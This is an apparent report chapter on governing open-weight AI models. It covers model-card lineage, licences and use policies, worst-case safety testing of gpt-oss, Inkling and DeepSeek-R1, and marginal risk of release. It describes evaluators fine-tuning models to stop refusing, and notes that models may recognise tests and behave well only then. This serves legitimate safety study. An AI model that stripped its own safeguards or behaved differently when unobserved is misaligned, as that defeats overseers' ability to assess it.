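Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a missing lineage. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. Developers can also build in a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's output, but current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. People make these changes to open-weight models, so for now a truthful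 model card is an easier and more dependable source.

### One model, two modifications

Version 1.2 of Larkspur-8B, the invented model from the previous section, helped with 4% of direct fraud requests, and with 71% after brief fine-tuning on harmless data. Suppose its card also states that the developer removed malware from the training data. A legal software firm fine-tunes version 1.2 on 20,000 contracts and publishes the result as Larkspur-Contracts. A volunteer then compresses Larkspur-Contracts by rounding its weights so it runs on a laptop, and uploads the copy.

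| Statement on Larkspur's card | After the firm's fine-tuning | After the volunteer's compression |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removed malware from the training data | Still true of the original training. The firm should describe the data it added | Still true. The volunteer added no data |
| The model helps with 4% of direct fraud requests | No longer reliable. The firm should repeat the 200 requests | The firm's new figure is a rough guide. The volunteer should repeat a sample of the requests |
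| Requests framed as fiction succeed far more often | Probably still true. The firm should retest | Probably still true. The volunteer should include some in the sample |
| Harmless fine-tuning can undo much of the safety training | Still true, and it may already have happened | Still true |
| Nobody has tested other languages | True until the firm tests them | True until somebody tests them |

The original documentation still describes a modified model's original training accurately, but its test results can't be relied on after any change to the model. Warnings are safer to repeat in the new documentation than reassurances, because someone who modifies a model for another purpose is unlikely to fix its weaknesses by accident.

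Whoever publishes a version should document it, since nobody else knows exactly what they changed. Chae and colleagues would let the firm refer to Larkspur's card but not copy it word for word, and would have it mark which parts still apply. They recommend at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. A volunteer who cannot do even that can still write: "Compressed from Larkspur-Contracts 1.0. I have not tested its safety." *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, divides responsibility similarly. Its annotators judged a derivative only on the data used to modify it. If the documents mentioned no such data, they marked it as undisclosed, however open the base model was.

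Documenting lineage also helps users learn about flaws discovered after release. If Larkspur's developer discovers a serious flaw in version 1.2 and corrects its card, someone running the laptop copy can find the correction by following the links back through Larkspur-Contracts. If the firm had not named its base model, the volunteer could not have supplied the missing link, and the user would have no reason to look for a correction.

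### Cards, use policies and licences

A model is supposed to come with three documents: a model card, an acceptable use policy and a licence. The model card gives readers information about the model. Larkspur's card, for example, reports how often the model helps with fraud. The use policy sets norms, such as a ban on fraud. The licence grants legal permission to use the model and attaches binding conditions to that permission. The use policy has legal force only if the licence or another contract incorporates it.

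Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most-downloaded models and found a stated licence for 85.0% but a reference to a use policy for only 21.2%. Permissive licences, which let people use, change, share and sell a work on minimal conditions, covered 307 models (61.4%), including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. The audit did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would raise the use-policy share to about 40%.

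An earlier count across Hugging Face had similar results. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found open-source licences on 61.5% of models and responsible AI licences, which contain use restrictions, on 12.1%. The number and wording of the restrictions varied between responsible AI licences.

### Why a separate use policy may not bind anyone

Suppose Larkspur's developer publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 and posts a policy on its website that forbids military use. A defence contractor then downloads the model and builds it into a lawful targeting system. Chae and colleagues, drawing mainly on United States law, describe four obstacles the developer would face in court.

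1. **The licence has already granted permission.** Apache 2.0 gives everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to reproduce, modify and distribute the work. Its conditions concern what people must include when they pass on copies, such as the licence text and existing notices, and none restricts the purpose of use. If the contractor meets these conditions, it has complied, and the policy tries to take back something the licence gave away. MIT's grant is similarly broad.
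2. **The contractor never agreed to the policy.** An open-source licence does not need agreement, because it is a permission from the copyright holder, and someone who copies outside its conditions may infringe copyright. A ban on military use is not among those conditions. The developer would have to enforce it as a contract, and the contractor did not sign or click anything.
3. **The contractor may not have known about it.** A court can sometimes infer agreement if a user had fair notice of the terms. However, US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a company merely links to, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). The developer's case is weaker still if the card does not mention the policy, or if the contractor downloaded a derivative from somebody else.
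4. **The weights may not be protected by copyright.** US copyright requires a human author, and weights are the output of an automated training process. No settled precedent exists. If copyright does not cover them, the contractor needed no permission in the first place, and the developer could not sue it for copyright infringement.

The first point is the strongest, although Chae and colleagues overstate it slightly. They cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 as showing that users need not accept the licence, but that section, reproduced in their appendix, concerns warranties that people may offer when they redistribute the work. Their argument does not depend on section 9. A developer could improve its position on the second and third points by making people tick a box before downloading, but the policy would still contradict the licence.

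The fourth point could also make custom licences harder to enforce. If weights have no copyright, a licence that contains a use policy can bind people only as a contract, which again requires their agreement. Fraud and other crimes remain illegal whatever the licence allows.

The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not allow them to discriminate between fields of use. A developer therefore has to choose between an approved licence and enforceable restrictions on use.

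### How four developers arrange their terms

| Models | Licence for the weights | Use restrictions | Stated response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's community licence | Part of the licence | Termination of the licence |
| Gemma, before version 4 | Google's terms of use | Part of the terms, by reference | Restricted use or termination |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None for use alone |
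| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Separate policy that the cards do not mention | Warnings, removal and similar steps |
| DeepSeek V3 (original) | DeepSeek's own licence | Attached to the licence | Restricted use |
| DeepSeek-R1 and the March 2025 V3 | MIT | None in the licence | None for use alone |

Meta's arrangement for Llama avoids the direct contradiction because the policy is part of the licence. People who redistribute a Llama derivative must also meet naming and attribution requirements. Qwen's arrangement is the weakest, and its policy's sanctions make more sense for customers of a hosted service than for people with their own copy. Licence terms can also vary within a model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights have an Apache licence, while the 3-billion version is for non-commercial use only.

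Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its earlier models, are the most far-reaching terms. They require anyone who shares a derivative to include the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement and to pass on a copy of the terms. A model also counts as a derivative if it was only trained to imitate Gemma using text that Gemma generated. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to do this on an offline computer. Chae and colleagues class Gemma's use policy as separate from a licence, but the terms for these models expressly incorporate it.

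In April 2026 Google abandoned this approach for new models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the move to Apache 2.0 as a way to spare developers the need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". According to an answer to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who use Gemma 4 through Google's API must still follow the old prohibited use policy and the service terms, unlike those who download the weights and run the model themselves.

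DeepSeek has moved the same way. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative forum discussion *DeepSeek-R1* pointed out that the company had put V2 and V3 under its own licence but R1 under MIT. Chae and colleagues describe DeepSeek's own licence as the rule for its non-distilled models, but this is no longer accurate. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 carry the MIT licence plus the terms of the Llama or Qwen models it built them on.

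When one model builds on another, several sets of terms can apply. For one model it hosts, NVIDIA names its own open model licence as the governing terms, then lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy as "additional information". A small company would probably need a lawyer to work out which of these it must follow.

### What survives downstream

People who republish a model often drop even its binding terms. Laufer and colleagues found that the licences differed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it. Developers who replaced the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms require them to pass on the licence's restrictions.

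Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models to the software projects that use them. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application's permissive licence dropped the model's restrictions. Licences written for AI models, many with use restrictions, were kept in only 0.4% of cases. These figures probably overstate actual violations, because the researchers looked for code that loads a model, and a program can fetch a model from Hugging Face without redistributing it. Still, someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn of the restrictions.

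Compliance is also poor for permissive licences, even though they impose few conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence did not include the full licence text. Where a model did have complete licence documents, only 5.75% of the applications using it preserved the copyright notice. However, 74.2% of the applications had complete licence documents of their own, so the problem seems to come more from model publishers' habits than from the difficulty of the task.

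### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models. Their version defines models and outputs, covers rights other than copyright, and adds a section on data. It attaches Meta's Llama 4 use policy as an exhibit and lets the developer end the licence after a serious breach. The model card takes the place of the copyright notice. Anyone who publishes a derivative must state in a card that they changed the model and must keep the earlier attributions, so disclosing part of a model's lineage would become a legal duty.

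The draft removes the contradiction between licence and policy, but it cannot create copyright in weights if the law recognises none. It also requires anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train and distribute another model to begin the new model's name with the original's. This rule is unworkable for a model derived from two models that both carry it, because the new name cannot begin with both of theirs.

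The industry has taken a different route with OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation introduced in 2025 to cover weights, code, data and documentation together. It addresses the poor fit between software licences and models without trying to control how people use the models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the project's blog, counted 48 groups of models released under the licence. NVIDIA plans to use it for future releases in four model families.

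Software could prevent some of the losses. Chae and colleagues suggest that repositories copy lineage information automatically when someone uploads a derivative, and that developers sign their cards cryptographically so that readers can detect changes. Jewitt, Li and colleagues built a prototype that checks applications for licence conflicts and recommends alternatives. It found a compatible licence in 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that most conflicts come from careless choices rather than irreconcilable terms.

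Critics of binding use policies doubt that anyone can enforce them. Violations are hard to detect on private computers, lawsuits are expensive, and the offender may live in another country. Chae and colleagues accept this and propose other forms of pressure: acknowledgement screens before a download, reports from users, reputation systems, and removal of models repeatedly linked to misuse. Acknowledgement screens and reputation systems may influence companies that want to behave well, but a criminal can ignore both. Chae and colleagues also list the effect of such measures on misuse as an open question, so for now it is only plausible that the measures help.

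Researchers worry that use restrictions will make legitimate work legally risky. Someone studying how easily a model produces malware has to ask it for malware, which a broad ban could forbid. Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules would reduce uncertainty and that disclosure places little burden on research. The point about disclosure is convincing for lineage, because naming a parent model does not stop anyone from studying it. Whether rules would reduce uncertainty depends on their wording, and a policy would need an explicit exception for safety testing before a cautious university could rely on it.

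## Risk assessment when anyone can modify the model

To find out what people could do with a downloaded model, safety testers have to modify it themselves. Developers have more often estimated the danger of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests, as Google did for its first Gemma models and Meta did for Llama 3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that this method tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will train the model further.

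A study of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much modifying a model can change its test results. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored above the rough human-expert baseline of 20%. Some of the improvement came from added skill and some from the model no longer refusing.

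A test of the released model gives a lower bound on what downloaders can do, because they can use the model as released or modify it. The most harmful result they can get, from any version and any way of using it, is at least as high as the released model's true score and can be far higher.

Testing a modified version brings the estimate closer to the maximum. But a failed attack proves only that one team with one budget failed, so Tse and colleagues go too far when they write that such tests provide "tighter upper bounds". The result is a good guide to the maximum if the testers were at least as skilled and well equipped as any likely attacker, and a risk assessment should give readers reason to believe they were.

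### Three test conditions

The same set of harmful requests can produce very different scores depending on what the testers run.

| Test condition | What the testers run | What the result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| With guardrails | The developer's hosted service, including its filters and monitoring | What people get from that service |
| Guardrail-free | The released weights, without the service's filters | What a downloader gets without changing the model |
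| Worst case | The weights after skilled testers have modified them to cause as much harm as possible | What a capable attacker could get |

Suppose the developer of Larkspur-8B, the invented model from earlier sections, also runs it on a website, where a filter blocks most fraud requests and only 1% succeed. A bank that downloads the weights doesn't get that filter, so it should expect a rate nearer the 4% that the developer measured without filters. The rate rose to 71% after harmless fine-tuning, which shows that modified copies can be much less safe. The worst case could be higher still, because the staff who fine-tuned the model were not trying to make it help fraudsters.

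Each test condition is useful to someone. A guardrail-free test is better evidence than a worst-case test of accidental harm to people who run the model unchanged, such as an ordinary user who asks a medical question. A guardrail-free test can still include attempts to trick the model. In December 2026 the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), one of the index's five components tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A good score would reassure a business that plans to use a model unchanged, but it would not rule out misuse by an attacker, who could retrain the model instead of tricking it.

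### From a threat scenario to an estimate

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who might cause the harm, what resources they have and which part of the task the model would make easier. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on published tricks, ready-made tools and versions of the model that others have modified. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, while professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

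The scenario determines which abilities to test. Tse and colleagues advise assessors to concentrate on "bottleneck" capabilities, those that most directly decide whether an attack can succeed. For a novice trying to grow a virus, the bottleneck may be working out why an experiment failed, since textbook facts are easy to find elsewhere. A capability test measures how well the model does such a task when it cooperates fully. Testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse, and should give it the tools a downloader would have, such as a web browser. They usually set harmless tasks that require the same skills as the dangerous one. This is safer than asking for a real weapon, but someone must then judge how far success at the harmless task would carry over to the dangerous one.

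A propensity test measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it agrees to harmful requests or takes damaging actions that nobody asked for. Good tendencies offer little protection against an attacker who can retrain the model, but they matter a great deal for preventing accidents, especially if the model can operate software by itself. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in real use.

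The assessor then needs to know how much time, data and computing power it takes to undo the safeguards. The evidence on the most promising safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data, is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. But when OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets, the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on the details. They add that precise comparisons are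 difficult because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed.

Safeguards that are hard to remove matter more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compared Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards on tests of biological, chemical and cyberattack abilities. The gap in dangerous ability between the safeguarded and modified versions widened with model size. A large model's refusal rate is therefore a worse guide to what the model can do once modified than the same rate on a small model.

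Assessors should use all this evidence to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They might ask how many people are likely to attempt the attack in a year, how many of them would use this model, how often it would turn a failed attempt into a successful one, and how many people a successful attack would hurt. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a formula. They weigh the model's abilities, the people who might exploit them and the settings in which the model will run against society's capacity to withstand the harm. They also say that estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API, because so much depends on whether safety training survives modification. They recommend that assessors report this uncertainty. Current tests of whether safeguards survive modification can make them seem stronger than they are.

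### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. It had assessed the larger model under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the unmodified gpt-oss-120b was below its indicative thresholds for High in all three areas.

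OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High in biology or cyberattacks by fine-tuning it, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In the companion study, Wallace and colleagues describe testing this by acting as an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. One version of the model almost never refused unsafe requests, and they trained others for skill in biology or hacking as well. They did not train a version for self-improvement, because the model was far from High in that area and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

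#### Biology

The researchers compared the version trained for biology with three open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already classified o3 as below High.

| Test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
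| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves. The procedures were not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. For each procedure, the scientists described what would happen if someone performed a step wrongly and asked for the cause. Twelve experts answered a sample of the questions to provide a human baseline. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss was worse than the experts at finding the errors.

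SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a web browser.

#### Cyberattacks

To assess hacking ability, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. Training raised its score on the final test slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. The researchers also set up five simulated networks that each required a sequence of steps, and no model got through any of them without hints.

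In biology, by contrast, most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and training the model to use a browser. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and the browser rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed at these tasks for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

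#### How far the conclusion reaches

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after modification. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance open models' abilities in biology, because on most tests at least one existing model came close to the modified gpt-oss. That comparison contributed to the decision to release the weights.

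Outsiders can identify weaknesses in the published method, and Wallace and colleagues list several. Their training data were small and incomplete, their software tools were basic, and someone could try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not modify the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those. This error is safer than the reverse because it overstates how much the release added to what attackers could already do.

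METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the modification, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability. OpenAI published several graphs for the version it had trained only to stop refusing. METR also asked how scores in biology and hacking changed when the model had more computing time for each answer, and OpenAI supplied these results for one test.

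Using o3 as a yardstick is harder to defend. A score below o3's is reassuring only if o3 was safely below High, which was also OpenAI's own judgement. In a blog post, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates a 35% chance that o3 would in retrospect meet the threshold for biological and related weapons, and a 25% chance for gpt-oss.

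Greenblatt also estimated severity, which OpenAI's verdict leaves out. He suggested that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, though he still expected it to save lives overall in the longer term. "In expectation" means an average weighted by probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 2 million deaths gives an expected 2,000, and so does a one-in-ten chance of 20,000. Society might prepare for those two dangers differently, so a full assessment would give the range of outcomes as well as the average. Greenblatt's figures are personal guesses, but they are easier to dispute than "did not reach High", which could describe a model that barely missed the threshold or one that was far below it.

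The findings about hacking cover models from August 2025 and should not reassure anyone about current ones. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before Firefox had delivered the fixes to users.

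### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. Company staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested how the models responded to direct requests for harmful content and to attempts to misuse them as agents. A third set of tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The harmless requests are useful because a model that refuses everything would look safe if tested only on harmful ones.

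Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling.

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and breaches of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being in a test |

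Testing found no abilities that would meaningfully add to the danger from existing open-weight models. Where safeguards were the issue, it found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. For the worst-case test, Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The variants gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk".

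Thinking Machines tested a wider range of subjects than OpenAI's study did. They include suicide and eating disorders, which are dangers to ordinary users, for whom the unmodified model's behaviour matters most. Thinking Machines used testers who specialise in each area, but its post contains no scores, so readers cannot tell how far the variants were behind a rival. The post also doesn't name the comparison models or say how many questions the testers asked. Someone who downloads Inkling can run new tests but cannot check the reported ones without figures to compare against.

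Thinking Machines describes its fine-tuning study as a test of worst-case capabilities, but it trained the variants only to stop refusing requests. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. An attacker could do the same to Inkling, so the study could underestimate the worst case. OpenAI's results suggest the error may be small, since ending refusals and adding web access accounted for most of the gain in biology, and specialist training added little in hacking. However, those results come from a single model that had already had extensive training before its release.

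### DeepSeek-R1: results that came after the release

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. In September, *Nature* published a paper by the company's researchers that included safety results with and without the guardrails of DeepSeek's hosted service. Publishing both sets of results was good practice. Tse and colleagues cite the paper as an example of useful peer review. They also use it to warn that if users can still trick a model into answering, better reasoning makes its harmful answers more practical, and that fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

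The results came about eight months after the release, too late to affect it. By August 2025, Wallace and colleagues had already identified three versions of R1, or of smaller models distilled from it, whose makers advertised them as "uncensored". A buyer who read the *Nature* paper could still decide to add a filter, and researchers could repeat the tests. But if the results without guardrails had been alarming, DeepSeek could no longer have withheld R1, only its next model. The risk policy it published in December 2026 moves such testing to before release.

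### How common adequate testing is

These three companies published more than most developers do. In May 2026 the research organisation RAND published a broader review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, covering open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. In it, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests were designed for closed models and miss the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4, and compare developers' practices with them. Only one of the 37 model families met all four, and most met none.

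The RAND review agrees with the smaller audit by Casper and colleagues, who found a tampering evaluation in the documents for only one of ten leading developers' models. Stephen Casper worked on both, so they are not fully independent, but the RAND review covers nearly four times as many model families and extends six months further. Inkling appeared too late to be included. For most of the 37 families, readers cannot judge from the available evaluations what a modified version could do, but this does not mean that most of the families are dangerous.

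### Is this too expensive for modest models?

A small developer could object that it can't afford OpenAI's method. The study needed biologists with doctorates, specialist data and some of the best training software in the world. A $1 million test would add half a per cent to the cost of a model that took $200 million to develop, but it could cost a university group more than the model itself if the group had only adapted a small model to translate Welsh. The group would also learn very little about biological weapons from the test.

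Proportionality offers a way to decide how much testing to expect. In European Union law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) applies these criteria to regulators who want developers to test their models. Sunishchal Dev co-wrote both this article and the RAND review. A test is suitable if it effectively helps achieve a legitimate aim, necessary if no less burdensome test would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive also co-wrote the article, lists computing power, development effort and disruption to deployment among the burdens to count.

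By this standard, the full biological test would not be justified for the Welsh translator. A less burdensome test could establish that the model is far too weak to matter, and the burden of the full one would clearly exceed its benefit. The full test would probably be justified for a model close to the best closed ones, because evaluators can't answer the question with a refusal rate and the possible harm is enormous. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend reserving the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and accepting simplified evaluation for models well below them.

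It is hard to know which models are well below them. Size is only a rough guide, and Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models could reach High if progress continues. A developer's impression of its own model isn't reliable either, particularly if the model refuses the questions that would reveal its abilities. The developer could instead run a short capability test on a version that does not refuse and compare the scores with those of a model that has already been thoroughly assessed. If the scores are clearly lower, the developer could reasonably stop there, but similar or higher scores would justify the expense of a thorough assessment.

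Such a screen is itself risky because someone has to make and store a version of the model without safeguards, which attackers could use if it leaked. OpenAI did not release its modified versions and gave only a general description of how it trained them. A small team without secure computers might do better to ask an outside laboratory to run the screen.

Most small developers start from someone else's model, so they can also rely on its assessment if they know their model's lineage. Tse and colleagues would have developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, design, available tools or release method. The Welsh group could cite a worst-case assessment of its base model and run a few inexpensive checks that refusals still work, since training on translations is unlikely to teach a model much virology. A group that had fine-tuned the same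 base on thousands of virology papers would need to repeat the biology tests.

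## Marginal risk and the decision to release

A worst-case test shows what a skilled attacker could get from a model. It does not settle whether the developer should publish the weights, because the attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Developers therefore often justify a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools:

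*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not*

Suppose fraudsters using existing models would cheat 10,000 people next year, and 10,300 if a company also published a new model. Even if they used the new model on 4,000 of those victims, its marginal risk would be only 300 victims, because they would have cheated the other 3,700 with existing models. Ryan Greenblatt's guess that gpt-oss would cause about 2,000 additional deaths is also an estimate of marginal risk.

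Marginal risk depends on what would have happened if the developer had withheld the model, which nobody can observe and which changes over time. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, most of the harm after the rival's release would happen anyway. Estimating marginal risk therefore involves forecasting what competitors will do.

### The argument for release and its premises

The usual argument runs as follows.

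1. People can already get equivalent capabilities from existing models or tools.
2. The new release would therefore add little harm.
3. A release that adds little harm is acceptable.

Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for a model that only replicates abilities people can already get cheaply and easily, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. OpenAI relied partly on the argument when it published gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines with Inkling. The argument is sound for most models, since a terrorist has no reason to download a model that is weaker than many others already available. It is less convincing for a model near the top of the field. Tse and colleagues also note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what already exists, so a developer's claim that its model is equivalent to existing ones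 may rest on little measurement.

#### Which existing model?

Suppose a new open-weight model solves 68 of 100 hacking tasks, while the best closed model solves 70 and the best existing open-weight model solves 50. The developer could truthfully report either that the new model trails the best closed model by 2 points or that it leads the best existing open-weight model by 18.

The 18 points are usually the better guide to marginal risk, because the guardrails around a closed model can stop a criminal from using its abilities. But Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safeguards through fine-tuning services, and that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. To the extent that attackers can already get the same help from the closed model, the 18 points overstate the risk added by the release.

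The developer also has to test both models equally hard. If it removes the new model's refusals but leaves a rival's in place, it will exaggerate the difference, as OpenAI probably did with gpt-oss. Testing its own model less thoroughly than rival models would make the release look safer than it is. Readers can check whether the tests were equal only if the model card names the comparison models and gives the conditions for each test.

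#### Cost and ease of use

Two models with the same capability score can be available to very different numbers of people. If 200 criminals can afford the hardware for an existing model and 20,000 can run a new one on a laptop, the release multiplies the number of potential attackers by a hundred without any advance in capability. Harm would also increase, though perhaps by less than a hundredfold, because well-funded criminals probably attempt more damaging crimes.

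Thinking Machines writes in its account of Inkling that a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or handling of images and audio would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The difficulty of removing safeguards is a weaker barrier than it appears, because one team can remove them and share the modified model. If an assessor finds that removal takes an expert two weeks, that is the delay before the first modified copy appears, and later users can use that copy without repeating the work.

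#### Benefits to defenders

A release can reduce some harms while increasing others. Thinking Machines gives two examples of defensive tools built by fine-tuning: the winning system in a US government contest to find and repair software flaws automatically, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which check content against a written safety policy.

But if attackers gain little because equivalent models already exist, defenders should gain little for the same reason. A developer who expects defenders to benefit much more has to explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a hospital may be legally barred from sending its records to an outside company, whereas a criminal can use any available service. Another is that defenders need to check thousands of systems cheaply, while an attacker needs only one weak system.

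The balance also depends on how quickly defenders can act. A model may find a flaw in minutes, but the software's maker still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Tse and colleagues accept that open release can strengthen a society's defences, provided that defenders adapt faster than models improve and spread to attackers. Defenders are probably worse placed in biology than in software, since a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software update.

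#### Many small steps

Tse and colleagues also warn, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the best open-weight model gets an attacker through each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Eight developers then release models one after another, each following a rule that a new model's success rate at each step may exceed that of the best existing open-weight model by no more than 5 percentage points.

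| Model | Success at each step | Increase over the previous model | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 60% | | 8% |
| Release 1 | 64% | 4 points | 11% |
| Release 2 | 68% | 4 points | 15% |
| Release 3 | 72% | 4 points | 19% |
| Release 4 | 76% | 4 points | 25% |
| Release 5 | 80% | 4 points | 33% |
| Release 6 | 84% | 4 points | 42% |
| Release 7 | 88% | 4 points | 53% |
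| Release 8 | 92% | 4 points | 66% |

Every developer obeyed the rule, yet the attacker's chance of success rose from about one in thirteen to about two in three. Releases 1 and 8 both appear as 4-point improvements in the test scores, but release 1 adds 3 percentage points to the chance of completing the attack and release 8 adds 13.

Developers could instead measure from a fixed starting point. If they agreed to stay within 15 points of the original 60%, release 4 would break the limit. Its developer could correctly object that release 3 is already public, so withholding release 4 would prevent little harm. Each decision has a modest effect, but the total is large because everyone decides the same way. One company cannot solve this, so a limit on the total would need an agreement between developers or a government rule.

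A fixed limit can become too strict, because an ability that was dangerous two years ago may be harmless once people have repaired the systems it threatened. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. That is sensible, but it leaves each developer to judge its own share of a collective problem.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

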